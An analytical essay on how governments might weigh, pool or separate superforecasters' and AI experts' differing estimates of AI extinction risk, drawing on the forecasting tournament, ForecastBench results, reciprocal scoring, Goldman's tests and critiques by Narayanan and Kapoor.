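Some advances in AI surprised everyone. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven mathematical problems, each with a $1 million reward, and before 2026 mathematicians had solved only one. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one that year. According to ERR Novaator's *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi*, OpenAI announced on 8 September that about 10,000 AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. The same article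 reports that on 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, produced with Anthropic's AI, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it.

Events given a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, so this miss proves little by itself. AI researchers did no better, since more than 1,000 of them gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem of this kind in a December 2024 survey that Todd cites. When both groups err in the same direction, reweighting them can't correct the error, because every weighted average lies between their estimates.

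It is also unclear whether the extinction figures should be corrected up or down. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI can handle only much shorter tasks in real research than benchmark trends imply, and that this gap widened between June and October 2026. Hanania's *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* argues that AI did improve very fast, as predicted, but that the growth and job losses expected from a world-changing technology have yet to appear. Todd likewise says that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on the economy so far. Extinction from AI would be an extreme transformation, so a good record of predicting benchmarks is weak evidence that a forecaster can predict it.

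### AI systems with track records of their own

Weighting forecasters by track record could also give AI systems some of the weight. ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, compares AI forecasters' accuracy with superforecasters'. Half of the comparison uses questions that software generates from data such as share prices, and the other half uses questions from prediction markets and similar websites. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the institute could no longer distinguish several AI systems' accuracy from the superforecasters'.

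The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41 in a test of whether it was less accurate than the superforecasters. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. These results don't prove that the systems are as accurate as the superforecasters, because a test can also fail to find a difference when there aren't enough questions yet. Even with a p-value of 0.14, the superforecasters could well be more accurate.

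Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the outcome, objected strongly. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human forecasts date from July 2024. The institute therefore has to adjust statistically for the difficulty of newer questions, and it acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although research has found that teams do better. An AI system can also do well on market questions by copying the market. Forecasts from GPT-4.5, an earlier model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was given. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, one respondent adds that with new AI systems entering every two weeks, one will eventually pass the human benchmark by chance.

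The copying objection has some support, but it applies to people too. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) found that, after allowing for the number of comparisons, none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had beaten the market prices they were given. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. The market questions therefore can't show that either had much insight beyond the price.

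Evidence from other contests increasingly favours AI systems. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that an AI system came third in the Metaculus Cup in spring 2026, behind two people. By November, Alexander judged that specialised AI forecasters equalled or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions, with general-purpose models about six months behind.

That still isn't a strong case for giving weight to AIRO's estimates of catastrophe, which are higher than the human experts'. AIRO uses general-purpose models from two companies, so the records of specialised systems such as Cassi's belong to different forecasters. Alexander notes that AI forecasters have also underestimated AI progress, and, according to Astral Codex Ten, there is much less evidence about how well they predict long-term or very strange events. Their record is therefore a weak basis for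 weights for the same reason as the superforecasters'.

### Why short-run records cannot test a 1% forecast

Even a long record of accurate forecasts may reveal little about how well someone estimates small probabilities. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 100 independent events. If the forecasts are right, there is a 37% chance that none of the events happens and an 8% chance that three or more do. If none happened, an analyst couldn't tell whether the forecaster's estimates were too high. Measuring the true rate to within half a percentage point would take about 1,600 such events.

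Ordinary accuracy scores are also barely affected by differences between small probabilities. If an event doesn't happen, a forecast of 3% gets a Brier score less than 0.001 worse than a forecast of 0.38%. If an event does happen, the gap between forecasts of 60% and 61% is about nine times as large. A superforecaster's excellent average could therefore come almost entirely from questions with mid-range probabilities. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute wrote in 2023 that forecasting low probabilities was "very little studied" and that the institute had begun a project on it.

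Waiting to see whether extinction occurs won't help much either. The superforecasters' median risk of AI extinction by 2030 was 0.0001%, and the experts' was 0.02%. If humanity survives until then, an official who started with equal weights should reduce the experts' weight from 50% to 49.995%. Survival until 2050 would reduce it to 49.7%. If extinction occurred, no official would be left to make the opposite adjustment, so direct experience can only shift weight towards the lower estimate very slowly, and never towards the higher one.

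An analyst could collect a group's forecasts of rare events in other fields, such as dam failures or coups. If the group gave a 3% chance to each of hundreds of events and only 0.4% of them happened, it would be overestimating risk in those fields. As with the benchmark results, though, the official would have to believe that this tendency carries over to AI extinction before discounting the group's estimate.

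### Scoring people on how well they predict others

Even when nobody can observe the outcome, analysts can measure how well people predict each other's forecasts, as the tournament's organisers did with reciprocal scoring. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) sets out the theory and tests it on short-run questions. The experiment supports the method as a way to make people work harder, but gives much weaker support for using the scores as weights.

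People rewarded for matching a superforecaster panel did about as well in their central forecasts as people rewarded for being right. But they did slightly worse (p = 0.03) on a measure that covered five points of each person's probability distribution, including the extremes. That may matter for AI extinction, which is an extreme outcome.

Karger and colleagues use three imaginary forecasters to show how the method could fail. Anna, Bob and Charlie must predict deaths from pandemics over a century, and they win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero without doing any work, and none of them would gain by changing their answer alone. If everyone knows that at least one of them always works hard, an answer of zero may no longer match, so the others do best by working hard too.

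This argument assumes that people who work hard expect to reach the same answer. But after four months of work and debate in the tournament, one group's estimate was 0.38% and the other's was 3%. Participants who knew about this split would have to predict how each group thinks as well as assess the evidence, and they could be good at predicting that without knowing anything about AI.

The model in the paper also assumes that each forecaster's information is correct on average. If a whole group shares a bias, a member who sees through it will lose money by saying so. Suppose a participant believes 3%, expects the others to say 0.38%, and cares three times as much about matching them as about being right. With penalties that grow with the square of the error, as in the paper's model, the best answer is

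(1 × 3% + 3 × 0.38%) / 4 = 1.04%

which is neither an honest belief nor a good prediction of the others. The tournament avoided this by asking separately for people's own estimates and for their guesses about each group.

Karger and colleagues suggest remedies for other failures, but none of them helps with a bias that nearly everyone shares. Large teams make it less tempting to withhold private information, because the other team is likely to have it too. If each of 50 people on that team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. Anonymous teams make it harder for friends to agree on answers in advance. Organisers can discourage laziness by making people's contributions visible.

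The Forecasting Research Institute reported that the tournament participants who best predicted others' views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. Weighting forecasts by accuracy at predicting others' views would therefore lower the pooled estimate. These participants may be the most careful thinkers, but they may also just hold typical opinions. Someone whose view is close to the majority's can predict the majority well by assuming others agree, while someone with an unusual view has to imagine a position they reject. If that explains the result, weighting by this score would count the majority's opinion twice.

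The method may be more useful to governments for comparing policies. During the Covid pandemic, Karger and colleagues asked two teams of a dozen highly accurate forecasters to predict each other's estimates of American deaths under 11 separate policies and two combinations of them. The exercise ranked the policies while officials still had decisions to make. In a similar exercise on AI, superforecasters and domain experts could estimate how much a particular safety rule would reduce the risk of extinction. The two groups might agree on which rules would help most even if they disagreed about the size of the risk.

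## Should policymakers defer to one group, or give each a different part of the question?

Past accuracy doesn't clearly favour either group, so an official needs some other reason to defer entirely to one of them, and an especially good reason to defer to the superforecasters. An official who adopts the superforecasters' 0.38% but sees even a 15% chance that the experts' 3% is right should use 0.77% instead, about twice as much. An official who adopts 3% but sees a 15% chance that the superforecasters are right would only need to lower it to 2.6%.

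### The case for the superforecasters

*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) gives three reasons for preferring the superforecasters. The paper is about biological risk, but much of its evidence comes from the 2022 tournament, and the reasoning would also apply to AI.

The participants who best predicted other people's forecasts were less worried about extinction. Among superforecasters, the best-predicting fifth put the risk of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4%, and the worst-predicting fifth put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. Clancy thinks people who can predict their opponents' answers probably understand their opponents' arguments. But the superforecasters outscored the experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Superforecasters are a small community and have discussed forecasts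 with each other for years, so their scores may partly reflect familiarity. Familiarity doesn't explain why the best-predicting experts were also less worried, but those experts might have predicted well because their own opinions were typical.

Clancy also suspects that the participants most worried about AI are pessimistic in general. The third of participants who were most concerned about AI gave a 0.14% chance that a natural event, such as an asteroid impact or a supervolcano, would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. The least concerned third gave 0.01%. AI has little bearing on these natural risks, so Clancy infers that one side is biased, more likely the experts. Pessimists have a reason to become experts on catastrophe, and their work rarely corrects their pessimism, while superforecasters lose points when they are too optimistic.

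This is suggestive, but the number of people an eruption kills depends on how well societies cope, so someone who thinks civilisation is fragile could consistently give higher estimates for both volcanoes and AI. The superforecasters' feedback also came mostly from short-run questions, which would not correct someone who was too optimistic about catastrophes.

The third reason is that there is little evidence on how specialists and generalists perform over longer periods. Clancy cites an experiment by Rhys in which academics and superforecasters predicted the effects of development programmes two to nine years later. Their best guesses were about equally accurate, but the superforecasters were better at giving ranges. Clancy also cites a 2014 report by Gary Ackerman, in which biosecurity experts and futurists estimated the chances of various groups using biological weapons between 2013 and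 2022. The midpoints of their estimates add up to 2.75 expected attacks and the low ends to 1.23. Apparently only one attack happened. But even if 2.75 were the right expectation, there would be a 24% chance of one attack or none, assuming attacks are independent, so this is very weak evidence that the group overestimated the risk.

Clancy gives the superforecasters a 3 in 4 chance of being right, which is some way short of deference. Weighting the two groups' estimates of AI extinction risk by the same odds would give 1.04%, with nearly three-quarters of that coming from the experts' estimate.

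The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz also thinks the superforecasters are "probably closer" to the truth, The Irish Times reported in September 2026, but she adds that predictions vary so much because "we are clueless". If nobody's forecast carries much information, officials have little reason to adopt the superforecasters' 0.38%, even if it is probably closer to the truth. Some of the variation also comes from comparing different questions. One group gave a 30.5% chance that AI would kill most of humanity by 2200, while the superforecasters gave a 2.1% chance that it would kill at least 10% of humanity by 2100.

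### The case for the experts

The main argument for deferring to AI experts is that they know more about how the technology works and where it is going. In the tournament (XPT), they forecast AI benchmarks better than the superforecasters did, and they were also closer on spending. The experts' median forecast for the most expensive AI training run by 2024 was about $65 million, while the superforecasters' was $35 million. Epoch AI's estimate for 2023 was already $60 million, according to *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs*.

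Researchers who need detailed estimates often choose specialists for this reason. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the study of 272 experts, surveyed AI risk specialists because generalists lack the knowledge to compare the severity of 24 technical types of risk, though it acknowledges that the specialists' probabilities may be less well calibrated. Participants in the workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) thought that meaningful estimates require people who understand both AI development and the field where the harm would occur, and that such people are very rare. They accepted that good generalists could compete with specialists on some estimates, but some participants doubted this for highly technical and novel ones.

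AI extinction risk is only partly a question about AI. To kill nearly everyone, an AI system would have to overcome governments and armies, and reach people in very remote places. Some tournament teams pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara, and perhaps ten thousand in uncontacted tribes that don't depend on the rest of civilisation. Someone who trains language models has no special knowledge of whether a pathogen would reach these people. *AIA Forecaster* notes that specialists are often poor forecasters even in their own field, and that superforecasting skill doesn't necessarily transfer from one field to another, which weakens the case for deferring to either group.

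The superforecasters heard the experts' arguments for months and weren't persuaded, which could be a reason to defer to them, but the discussions may not have been a fair test of those arguments. One superforecaster who took AI risk more seriously recalled that many of the others saw recent progress as another round of hype, and that it was hard to get them to look closely. The organisers had also spread the debate across 59 questions, which left little time for the main disagreements about AI.

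Karger, who ran the tournament, declines to give either group more weight. In the interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Karger said that both groups may be unrepresentative. Some unworried superforecasters had declined to take part, and the most worried experts may have been too busy working on the risks to spend 50 hours on the tournament. If so, the real gap between the groups is wider than the tournament measured. Karger also predicted in 2024 that the accuracy results would be muddled, with the experts perhaps ahead on AI, which is roughly what happened.

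### Goldman's tests for choosing between experts

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use to decide which expert to trust: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, signs of bias and track records.

Laypeople usually can't check experts' technical claims, so Goldman suggests watching how the experts debate. If one expert answers every objection and the other repeatedly fails to, the first probably knows more. This test doesn't help here, because both sides had answers to each other's points, and in the 2023 follow-up each could summarise the other's case well. Goldman also warns that quick, smooth replies may only reflect practice at debating.

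Counting experts is less informative than it looks. Suppose expert X believes a claim H, and expert Y agrees. Goldman shows that Y's agreement adds evidence only if

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false)

For example, suppose an official puts the odds at 4 to 1 in favour of H after hearing X's opinion, and Y then agrees with X. If Y would agree 90% of the time whether or not X was right, the odds stay at 4 to 1. If Y would agree 90% of the time when X was right but only 60% of the time when X was wrong, the odds rise to 6 to 1.

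The members of either group were probably not independent enough for agreement within it to be strong evidence. The tournament's background material on AI risk listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were 5%, so any agreement among the experts could be partly because they had read the same figures. In any case, the experts have no consensus. Hanania points to a 2022 chart in which experts' estimates of extinction risk run from 0.1% to 100%, spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale.

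Credentials don't help policymakers much in deciding which group to defer to, because no institution certifies anyone's ability to forecast extinction. People earn a doctorate in machine learning for knowledge of the field, and the title of superforecaster for accuracy on short-run questions.

Outsiders can look for bias more easily. Goldman cites a study by Friedberg and colleagues, which found that 38% of non-profit-sponsored studies of new cancer drugs reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. AI safety researchers' funding depends partly on other people taking the risk seriously. AI companies' employees have an interest in reassuring regulators, though Véliz suspects that some alarming forecasts are partly marketing. Most superforecasters have less at stake, so this test slightly favours them. But it doesn't show how far to discount the experts'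 3% estimate, and Goldman notes that a bias shared by a whole field is especially hard for outsiders to detect.

Goldman thinks track record may be the best evidence of whom to trust, because claims that only an expert can assess today may become easy for anyone to check later. Few people can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether it happens. Forecasts of AI benchmark results can be checked in the same way, and the results favour the experts, but a forecast of extinction can't be checked in time to help policymakers decide whom to trust.

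The five tests therefore give officials slight reasons to trust both the superforecasters and the experts, but not enough to justify ignoring either group.

### Splitting the question

An official could instead use each group for the part of the question it is better placed to answer. One way is to separate when very capable AI will arrive from what will happen if it does. If A is the arrival of AGI by 2070, then

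P(extinction) = P(A) × P(extinction | A) + P(not A) × P(extinction | not A)

The second product is the remainder. It covers extinction by less capable AI, and by AGI that arrives between 2070 and 2100.

The organisers collected most of these inputs in a survey after the tournament, between November 2022 and February 2023. They defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labour, or AI that transformed the world as profoundly. Hadshar reports that the median superforecaster gave AGI a 13% chance of arriving by 2070, and the median AI expert gave it 20%. Asked to assume that AGI had arrived by 2070, the superforecasters put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 1% and the experts put it at 6%.

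In the tournament, where forecasts did not assume AGI by 2070, the same people's median estimates were 0.225% for superforecasters and 2% for experts. (These are lower than 0.38% and 3% because only some of the participants answered the survey.) Assuming AGI by 2070 more than quadrupled the superforecasters' estimate and tripled the experts'.

The survey didn't include a question about extinction risk if AGI had *not* arrived by 2070, but the other figures imply an answer. For the superforecasters, cases with AGI by 2070 contribute 13% × 1%, or 0.13 percentage points, of their 0.225% total. The other 0.095 points must come from the 87% of cases without AGI by 2070, which implies a risk of about 0.11% in those cases. The same calculation for the experts gives 1%.

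The table combines each group's timing with each group's view of the danger. The 60% in the last two rows is an invented input.

| Chance of AGI by 2070 | Extinction risk if it arrives | Extinction risk if it doesn't (derived) | Total by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters: 13% | Superforecasters: 1% | 0.11% | 0.23% |
| Experts: 20% | Superforecasters: 1% | 0.11% | 0.29% |
| Superforecasters: 13% | Experts: 6% | 1% | 1.65% |
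| Experts: 20% | Experts: 6% | 1% | 2% |
| Invented: 60% | Superforecasters: 1% | 0.11% | 0.64% |
| Invented: 60% | Experts: 6% | 1% | 4% |

It hardly matters which group supplies the timing. Switching from the superforecasters' timing to the experts' raises the total by at most about a quarter, while switching from the superforecasters' view of the danger to the experts' raises it about sevenfold. The pattern holds in the running example if the derived column is raised until the superforecasters' own total is 0.38% and the experts' is 3%. The experts' timing with the superforecasters' view of the danger then gives 0.43%, and the superforecasters' timing with the experts' view gives 2.7%.

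By 2026 the choice of whose timing to use mattered even less, because the two groups' timelines had nearly converged. The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it did, a 75% chance of arriving by 2065, which implies a 60% chance of AGI by 2065. The invented 60% is close to this, but the panel's definition of AGI covers only non-physical work, so it is easier to meet than the 2022 survey's.

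In the last two rows, a 60% chance of AGI by 2070 almost triples the superforecasters' total, from 0.23% to 0.64%. But their actual estimate of AI catastrophe barely changed between 2022 and 2026, even though they had come to expect AGI much sooner. Perhaps they now think AGI would be less dangerous, or perhaps they never based their overall estimate on a view about timing. In either case, an official can't safely combine new timelines with conditional estimates from 2022.

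### How far to trust the conditional estimates

The conditional estimates are rough because only 23 AI experts gave them, with no discussion or reward for accuracy. The question, as the organisers quote it, also did not require that AI cause the human extinction. The superforecasters' median for extinction from *any* cause was already 1% in the tournament, so some of the apparent quadrupling may come from risks unrelated to AI.

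People's answers are also not always consistent. In the tournament, the superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI existed. Their median in the later survey was only 13% for AGI by 2070. A stricter definition of AGI in the survey could explain the difference, but an official who wants the superforecasters' timing would have to choose between very different numbers.

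Their answers about the causes of progress conflict even more sharply with their timelines. *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs* entered participants' forecasts of AI spending and algorithmic progress into a model from Epoch AI. With the superforecasters' inputs, the model gives a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070, while their direct forecast was 3.75%. For the experts, the figures were 65% and 16%. The two definitions of transformative AI differ, and participants can supply inputs without accepting the model. But the choice between 53% and 3.75% matters, because using 53% with the superforecasters' estimate of the danger from transformative AI, which was also 1%, would raise their total from 0.225% to about 0.62%.

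The choice of milestone matters too. The AI experts put extinction risk at 6% if AGI arrived by 2070, but at only 3% if transformative AI arrived by then. The survey defined transformative AI as AI that pushed annual world economic growth above 15%, and the experts may have thought a booming economy meant things were going well. With transformative AI as the milestone, more than three-quarters of each group's total risk falls in the remainder, so the split explains very little.

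Splitting a forecast into more steps can make it less accurate. If each of six steps has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all six is 26%. Someone who puts each step at 70% gets 12%, so an error of ten percentage points per step more than halves the estimate. The estimate will also be too low if the steps leave out other routes to the same outcome. It can also be too high, because people who can't picture a very unlikely step may give it a moderate probability.

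One very low answer can also make the whole result very low. When superforecasters reviewed Joseph Carlsmith's six-step argument about AI takeover, one of them gave the first four steps 80%, 90%, 37.5% and 37.5%. The last two steps, that AI would disempower humanity and that this would be an existential catastrophe, got 0.1% each. The product is about 1 in 10 million, although this forecaster found most of the argument fairly plausible.

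### Dividing up the danger itself

The groups disagree mainly about what happens after AGI arrives, so treating its timing as a separate question doesn't resolve most of the dispute. An official still has to choose between the 1% and 6% estimates or pool them.

Part of that gap comes from a disagreement about speed. When the survey asked about extinction by 2200, again assuming AGI by 2070, the superforecasters' estimate rose from 1% to 3%, while the experts' rose only from 6% to 7%. That makes the experts' figure a little over twice the superforecasters', instead of six times. The superforecasters seem to expect any disaster to unfold much more slowly, and a government could ask both groups why.

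A government could also divide the question into parts that require different knowledge. AI experts are better placed to judge whether AGI would pursue goals that threaten human survival. Superforecasters, along with people who study war and disease, may be better at judging whether AGI would succeed against human resistance. The inputs below are invented, but each group's own answers multiply to its actual estimate of 1% or 6%.

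| Chance that AGI pursues dangerous goals (invented) | Chance that it then causes extinction by 2100 (invented) | Extinction risk if AGI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters: 20% | Superforecasters: 5% | 1% |
| Experts: 30% | Superforecasters: 5% | 1.5% |
| Superforecasters: 20% | Experts: 20% | 4% |
| Experts: 30% | Experts: 20% | 6% |

If the AI experts answer the AI question and the superforecasters answer the question about human resistance, the combined estimate is 1.5%. Swapping the questions gives 4%. The first assignment is easier to defend, but an official who had already seen the answers could choose whichever assignment gave the estimate they preferred.

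Policymakers would be safer asking both groups every part of the question and publishing every combination of their answers. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute tried a small version of this, asking 8 experts and 10 superforecasters how fast AI would progress, and how it would affect society, under several hypothetical scenarios. A government that did the same for extinction would need scenarios that covered every possibility, including AI progress slower than either group expected. Otherwise the scenarios' probabilities wouldn't add up to 100%, and the answers couldn't be combined into a total probability of extinction.

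## Are the estimates too unreliable to combine?

Pooling the estimates, weighting them or deferring to one group makes sense only if the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3% contain some information about the risk. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that they do. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that governments should not rely on such estimates when deciding whether to restrict AI. They republished the essay in October 2026, when policymakers were paying more attention than ever to "p(doom)", a person's probability of an AI catastrophe. Other critics accept collecting the estimates but think that averaging them hides what officials most need to know.

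### The case against using the numbers

The argument has five premises:

1. A government that limits people's freedom because of a probability must be able to justify that probability to the public.
2. Forecasters can justify a probability only with similar past cases, a reliable theory, or a record of skill at similar forecasts.
3. No past case is similar enough to AI extinction.
4. No reliable theory predicts it.
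5. Nobody can measure a forecaster's skill at predicting it.

Governments therefore shouldn't limit people's freedom based on these estimates. But both authors think forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects can be useful to governments, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. Their main concern is with measures such as a ban on releasing AI models openly, which would burden some people because of a danger they might reasonably doubt.

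Insurers can justify their probabilities with past cases. Their estimate of a driver's accident risk might change by 20% depending on which past drivers they use, but that is accurate enough for setting premiums. Political events are harder to compare with past cases, but Philip Tetlock argues that even Greece's possible exit from the euro resembled earlier failed negotiations and forced currency conversions. For AI extinction, people have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these comparisons can show whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

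Thousands of past cases may not be enough to make an estimate reliable either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal discusses a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, in which the number of deaths followed a regular statistical pattern. Extending that pattern to the whole human population gives a 3-in-a-billion chance that terrorists will cause extinction within 50 years. But the attacks in the data are about ten million times smaller than one that would kill everyone, and a very slight bend in the curve would make the probability a thousand times lower.

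Asteroids are the exception, because physics provides a theory for estimating the risk. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use them to work out how often large ones should occur. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. There is no comparable theory of how AI will develop and how governments will respond. Some researchers estimate the computing power that human-level AI would need from comparisons with the brain, but that calculation is much less reliable, and it doesn't address whether people would lose control of the AI.

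To show why track records can't fill the gap, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters. F knows the true probability of every event. G knows it too, but never gives an answer below 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and the two people forecast different events. F would need roughly a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of outscoring G under the logarithmic rule, and about a trillion under the Brier score. If G's lowest permitted answer is ε, the numbers grow in proportion to

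1/ε⁴ (logarithmic) and 1/ε⁶ (Brier)

G is only slightly wrong about a small share of events, so luck on the other questions has a much larger effect than these errors.

The authors also suspect that the estimates are too high, because of who chooses to work on AI and because a high p(doom) has become a sign of commitment among some safety researchers. Scoring may also push estimates up. A forecaster who thinks a risk is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 1% maximises their expected score by reporting the mean, 0.37%, even though their median is 0.1%. This objection is weaker than the one about who works on AI, because the mean is the right figure for calculating expected losses and the tournament didn't pay people directly for the accuracy of their forecasts for 2100.

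### Replies to the argument

The premise about skill is too strong as a general claim about rare events. The thought experiment needs so many forecasts because 99% of the events have probabilities above 1%, where F and G give the same answers. If both forecasters answered the same set of about a thousand questions, all with true probabilities below 1%, F would have a 95% chance of outscoring G under the logarithmic rule. But those events wouldn't resemble AI extinction, so Narayanan and Kapoor are still right about that case.

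Harford sees some hope in forecasts of smaller AI disasters, such as one that kills a thousand people, because we can check whether they happen. Such forecasts could expose people who exaggerate or dismiss AI's dangers in general. But going from a thousand deaths to eight billion requires the kind of extrapolation that went wrong with terrorism.

Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, defends putting numbers on unprecedented events. She worked at Metaculus and, before that, the Forecasting Research Institute, so she knows the practice well and has some stake in it. One of her examples is nuclear war, where governments have to consider how a conflict might escalate even though nuclear weapons have been used in only one war.

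Another example is Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Metaculus forecasters put the chance of an invasion before 2023 at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, thirteen days before it happened. Newspapers were still publishing confident predictions that Russia wouldn't invade. The forecasters summarised confusing news well, but they could draw on many past invasions, and everyone learned the answer within weeks.

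Hickman's best argument is that numbers make disagreements easier to examine. She imagines one person who puts existential risk from AI at 1 in a million and another who puts it at 10%. If an AI-assisted cyberattack shut down the American power grid for a day, the first would raise their estimate to 1 in 1,000 and the second to 10.2%. The attack would surprise only the first person, who had given it a 1% chance, while the second had given it 80%.

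The first person's numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of the attack and a 1-in-1,000 chance that it leads to catastrophe imply a total risk of at least 1 in 100,000, ten times the 1 in a million that this person started with. The error supports Hickman's point, because nobody could have found it if the person had only said "very unlikely".

Words are also a poor substitute for probabilities. Morgan reports in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* that senior members of a US Environmental Protection Agency advisory board put numbers on terms proposed for the agency's cancer guidelines. The lowest probability they associated with "likely" varied about 10,000-fold among members. The gap between 0.38% and 3% is only eightfold, so a government that replaced both numbers with "unlikely" could create more confusion than it removed.

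Narayanan and Kapoor also make implicit estimates. When Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, described her p(doom) of 15% as optimistic, they replied that it was about a thousand times too high to count as optimistic. This puts their threshold for optimism at around 0.015%, or 1/25 of the superforecasters' median. They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. Hickman asks by how much, which is a fair question because Narayanan and Kapoor have no past cases, theory or track record to support that prediction either.

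An official who refuses to name a probability still has to decide whether to adopt safety measures. Rejecting one because it costs too much implies that the risk is below some level, whether or not anyone calculates that level. This commits the official only to the risk being below that level, not to a precise estimate, but the public could still ask for a justification.

Much then depends on who has to provide the justification. Narayanan and Kapoor place that burden on people who want restrictions, so they set aside the possibility that the estimates are too low. That principle is reasonable for laws that limit freedom, but inaction can also impose risks on people who never agreed to them. Carissa Véliz, who is sceptical of the doom forecasts, told The Irish Times that the people who bear most of the risk from AI are not the ones making the decisions.

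A reader of the essay raised a different problem, which is that estimates of extinction risk can already account for people's efforts to prevent it. If astronomers were sure that governments would deflect any dangerous asteroid, they would put the probability of extinction near zero, but abandoning the deflection programme for that reason would be a mistake. Analysts can estimate what the danger from asteroids would be without any human response, but they can't easily do this for AI, because companies try to make their systems controllable as part of making a good product. Neither 0.38% nor 3% therefore shows how much a new policy would help, which requires a separate estimate.

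The essay makes a strong case that neither estimate can justify a coercive law by itself. It doesn't show that officials would decide better without the estimates, because all its objections apply equally to the belief that the risk is negligible.

### Why some analysts keep experts' views separate

In an earlier debate among climate researchers, Keith (1996) argued in *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments* that difficulty in combining opinions should serve as a warning. If experts hold very different models, Keith thinks the analyst should look for another kind of policy analysis instead of a better formula.

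Keith argues that analysts want a single figure because they misjudge who will use it. They often write as though they were preparing a cost-benefit calculation for a benevolent world dictator, who needs one probability. Real climate decisions involve many people with different responsibilities, and an analysis that runs from emissions to global welfare leaves out much of what they need. AI policy is similar. An agency that tests models for dangerous abilities needs to know which abilities the forecasters fear, and it can't learn that from a figure of 1.69%.

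Granger Morgan, Keith's colleague in several of these studies, gives similar advice. Averaging experts who use different scientific models can produce a result that represents nobody's judgement. This may well be true of the arithmetic pool of 1.69%, which is more than four times the median superforecaster's estimate and just over half the median expert's. Morgan especially warns analysts against pooling opinions before entering them into a non-linear model, because the model's result for the average input isn't the average of its results.

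Morgan was also the lead author of 2009 guidance for the US Climate Change Science Program (CCSP 5.2). It recommends running the analysis separately for each school of thought when their opinions barely overlap, so officials can see whether the disagreement affects the decision. If the opinions overlap a lot, the method of combining them makes little difference. *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis do not hold*, a 2016 paper on restoring rivers, repeats the advice and adds that large differences between experts aren't necessarily bad, because they can reveal different schools of thought.

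Morgan and Keith's interviews with climate scientists show how agreement on a headline figure can hide such differences. All but one of 16 experts largely agreed about how much the world would warm if carbon dioxide doubled. They disagreed much more about how the temperature difference between the equator and the poles would change, and some disagreed on whether it would grow or shrink. The experts had widely discussed the warming figure, which may have led them to similar answers despite their different models.

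This advice is difficult to apply to AI because the tournament's organisers grouped people as superforecasters or AI experts by how they recruited them, not by school of thought. According to the quartiles that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, a quarter of the AI experts put extinction risk at 0.25% or less, which is below the median superforecaster's estimate. Another quarter put it at 12% or more. The estimates in the running example therefore fall within the middle half of the AI experts' answers. An analyst who followed the climate guidance closely would group people by what they expect advanced AI to do, then run the analysis for each view.

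Morgan's advice also requires that somebody have predictive expertise, which may not be the case for AI extinction. Morgan doubts that such expertise exists for many questions that depend on how individuals and societies behave, a view close to Narayanan and Kapoor's. If nobody has it, keeping the two groups' estimates separate wouldn't make either of them informative.

### Reporting an interval with reasons

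The simplest alternative to pooling is to report the two groups' medians as a range, from 0.38% to 3%. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* (2018) offers a precedent, since it allows experts to give upper and lower bounds on a probability instead of a single value. But those bounds express an expert's own uncertainty, which a range between two groups' medians doesn't show.

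The interval from 0.38% to 3% also leaves out many of the estimates. Its endpoints are the two groups' medians, so half the superforecasters were at or below 0.38% and half the AI experts were at or above 3%. Another quarter of the experts were at or below 0.25%, which puts more than half of the 117 respondents outside the interval or on its edge. An official who publishes the interval should therefore publish the quartiles too.

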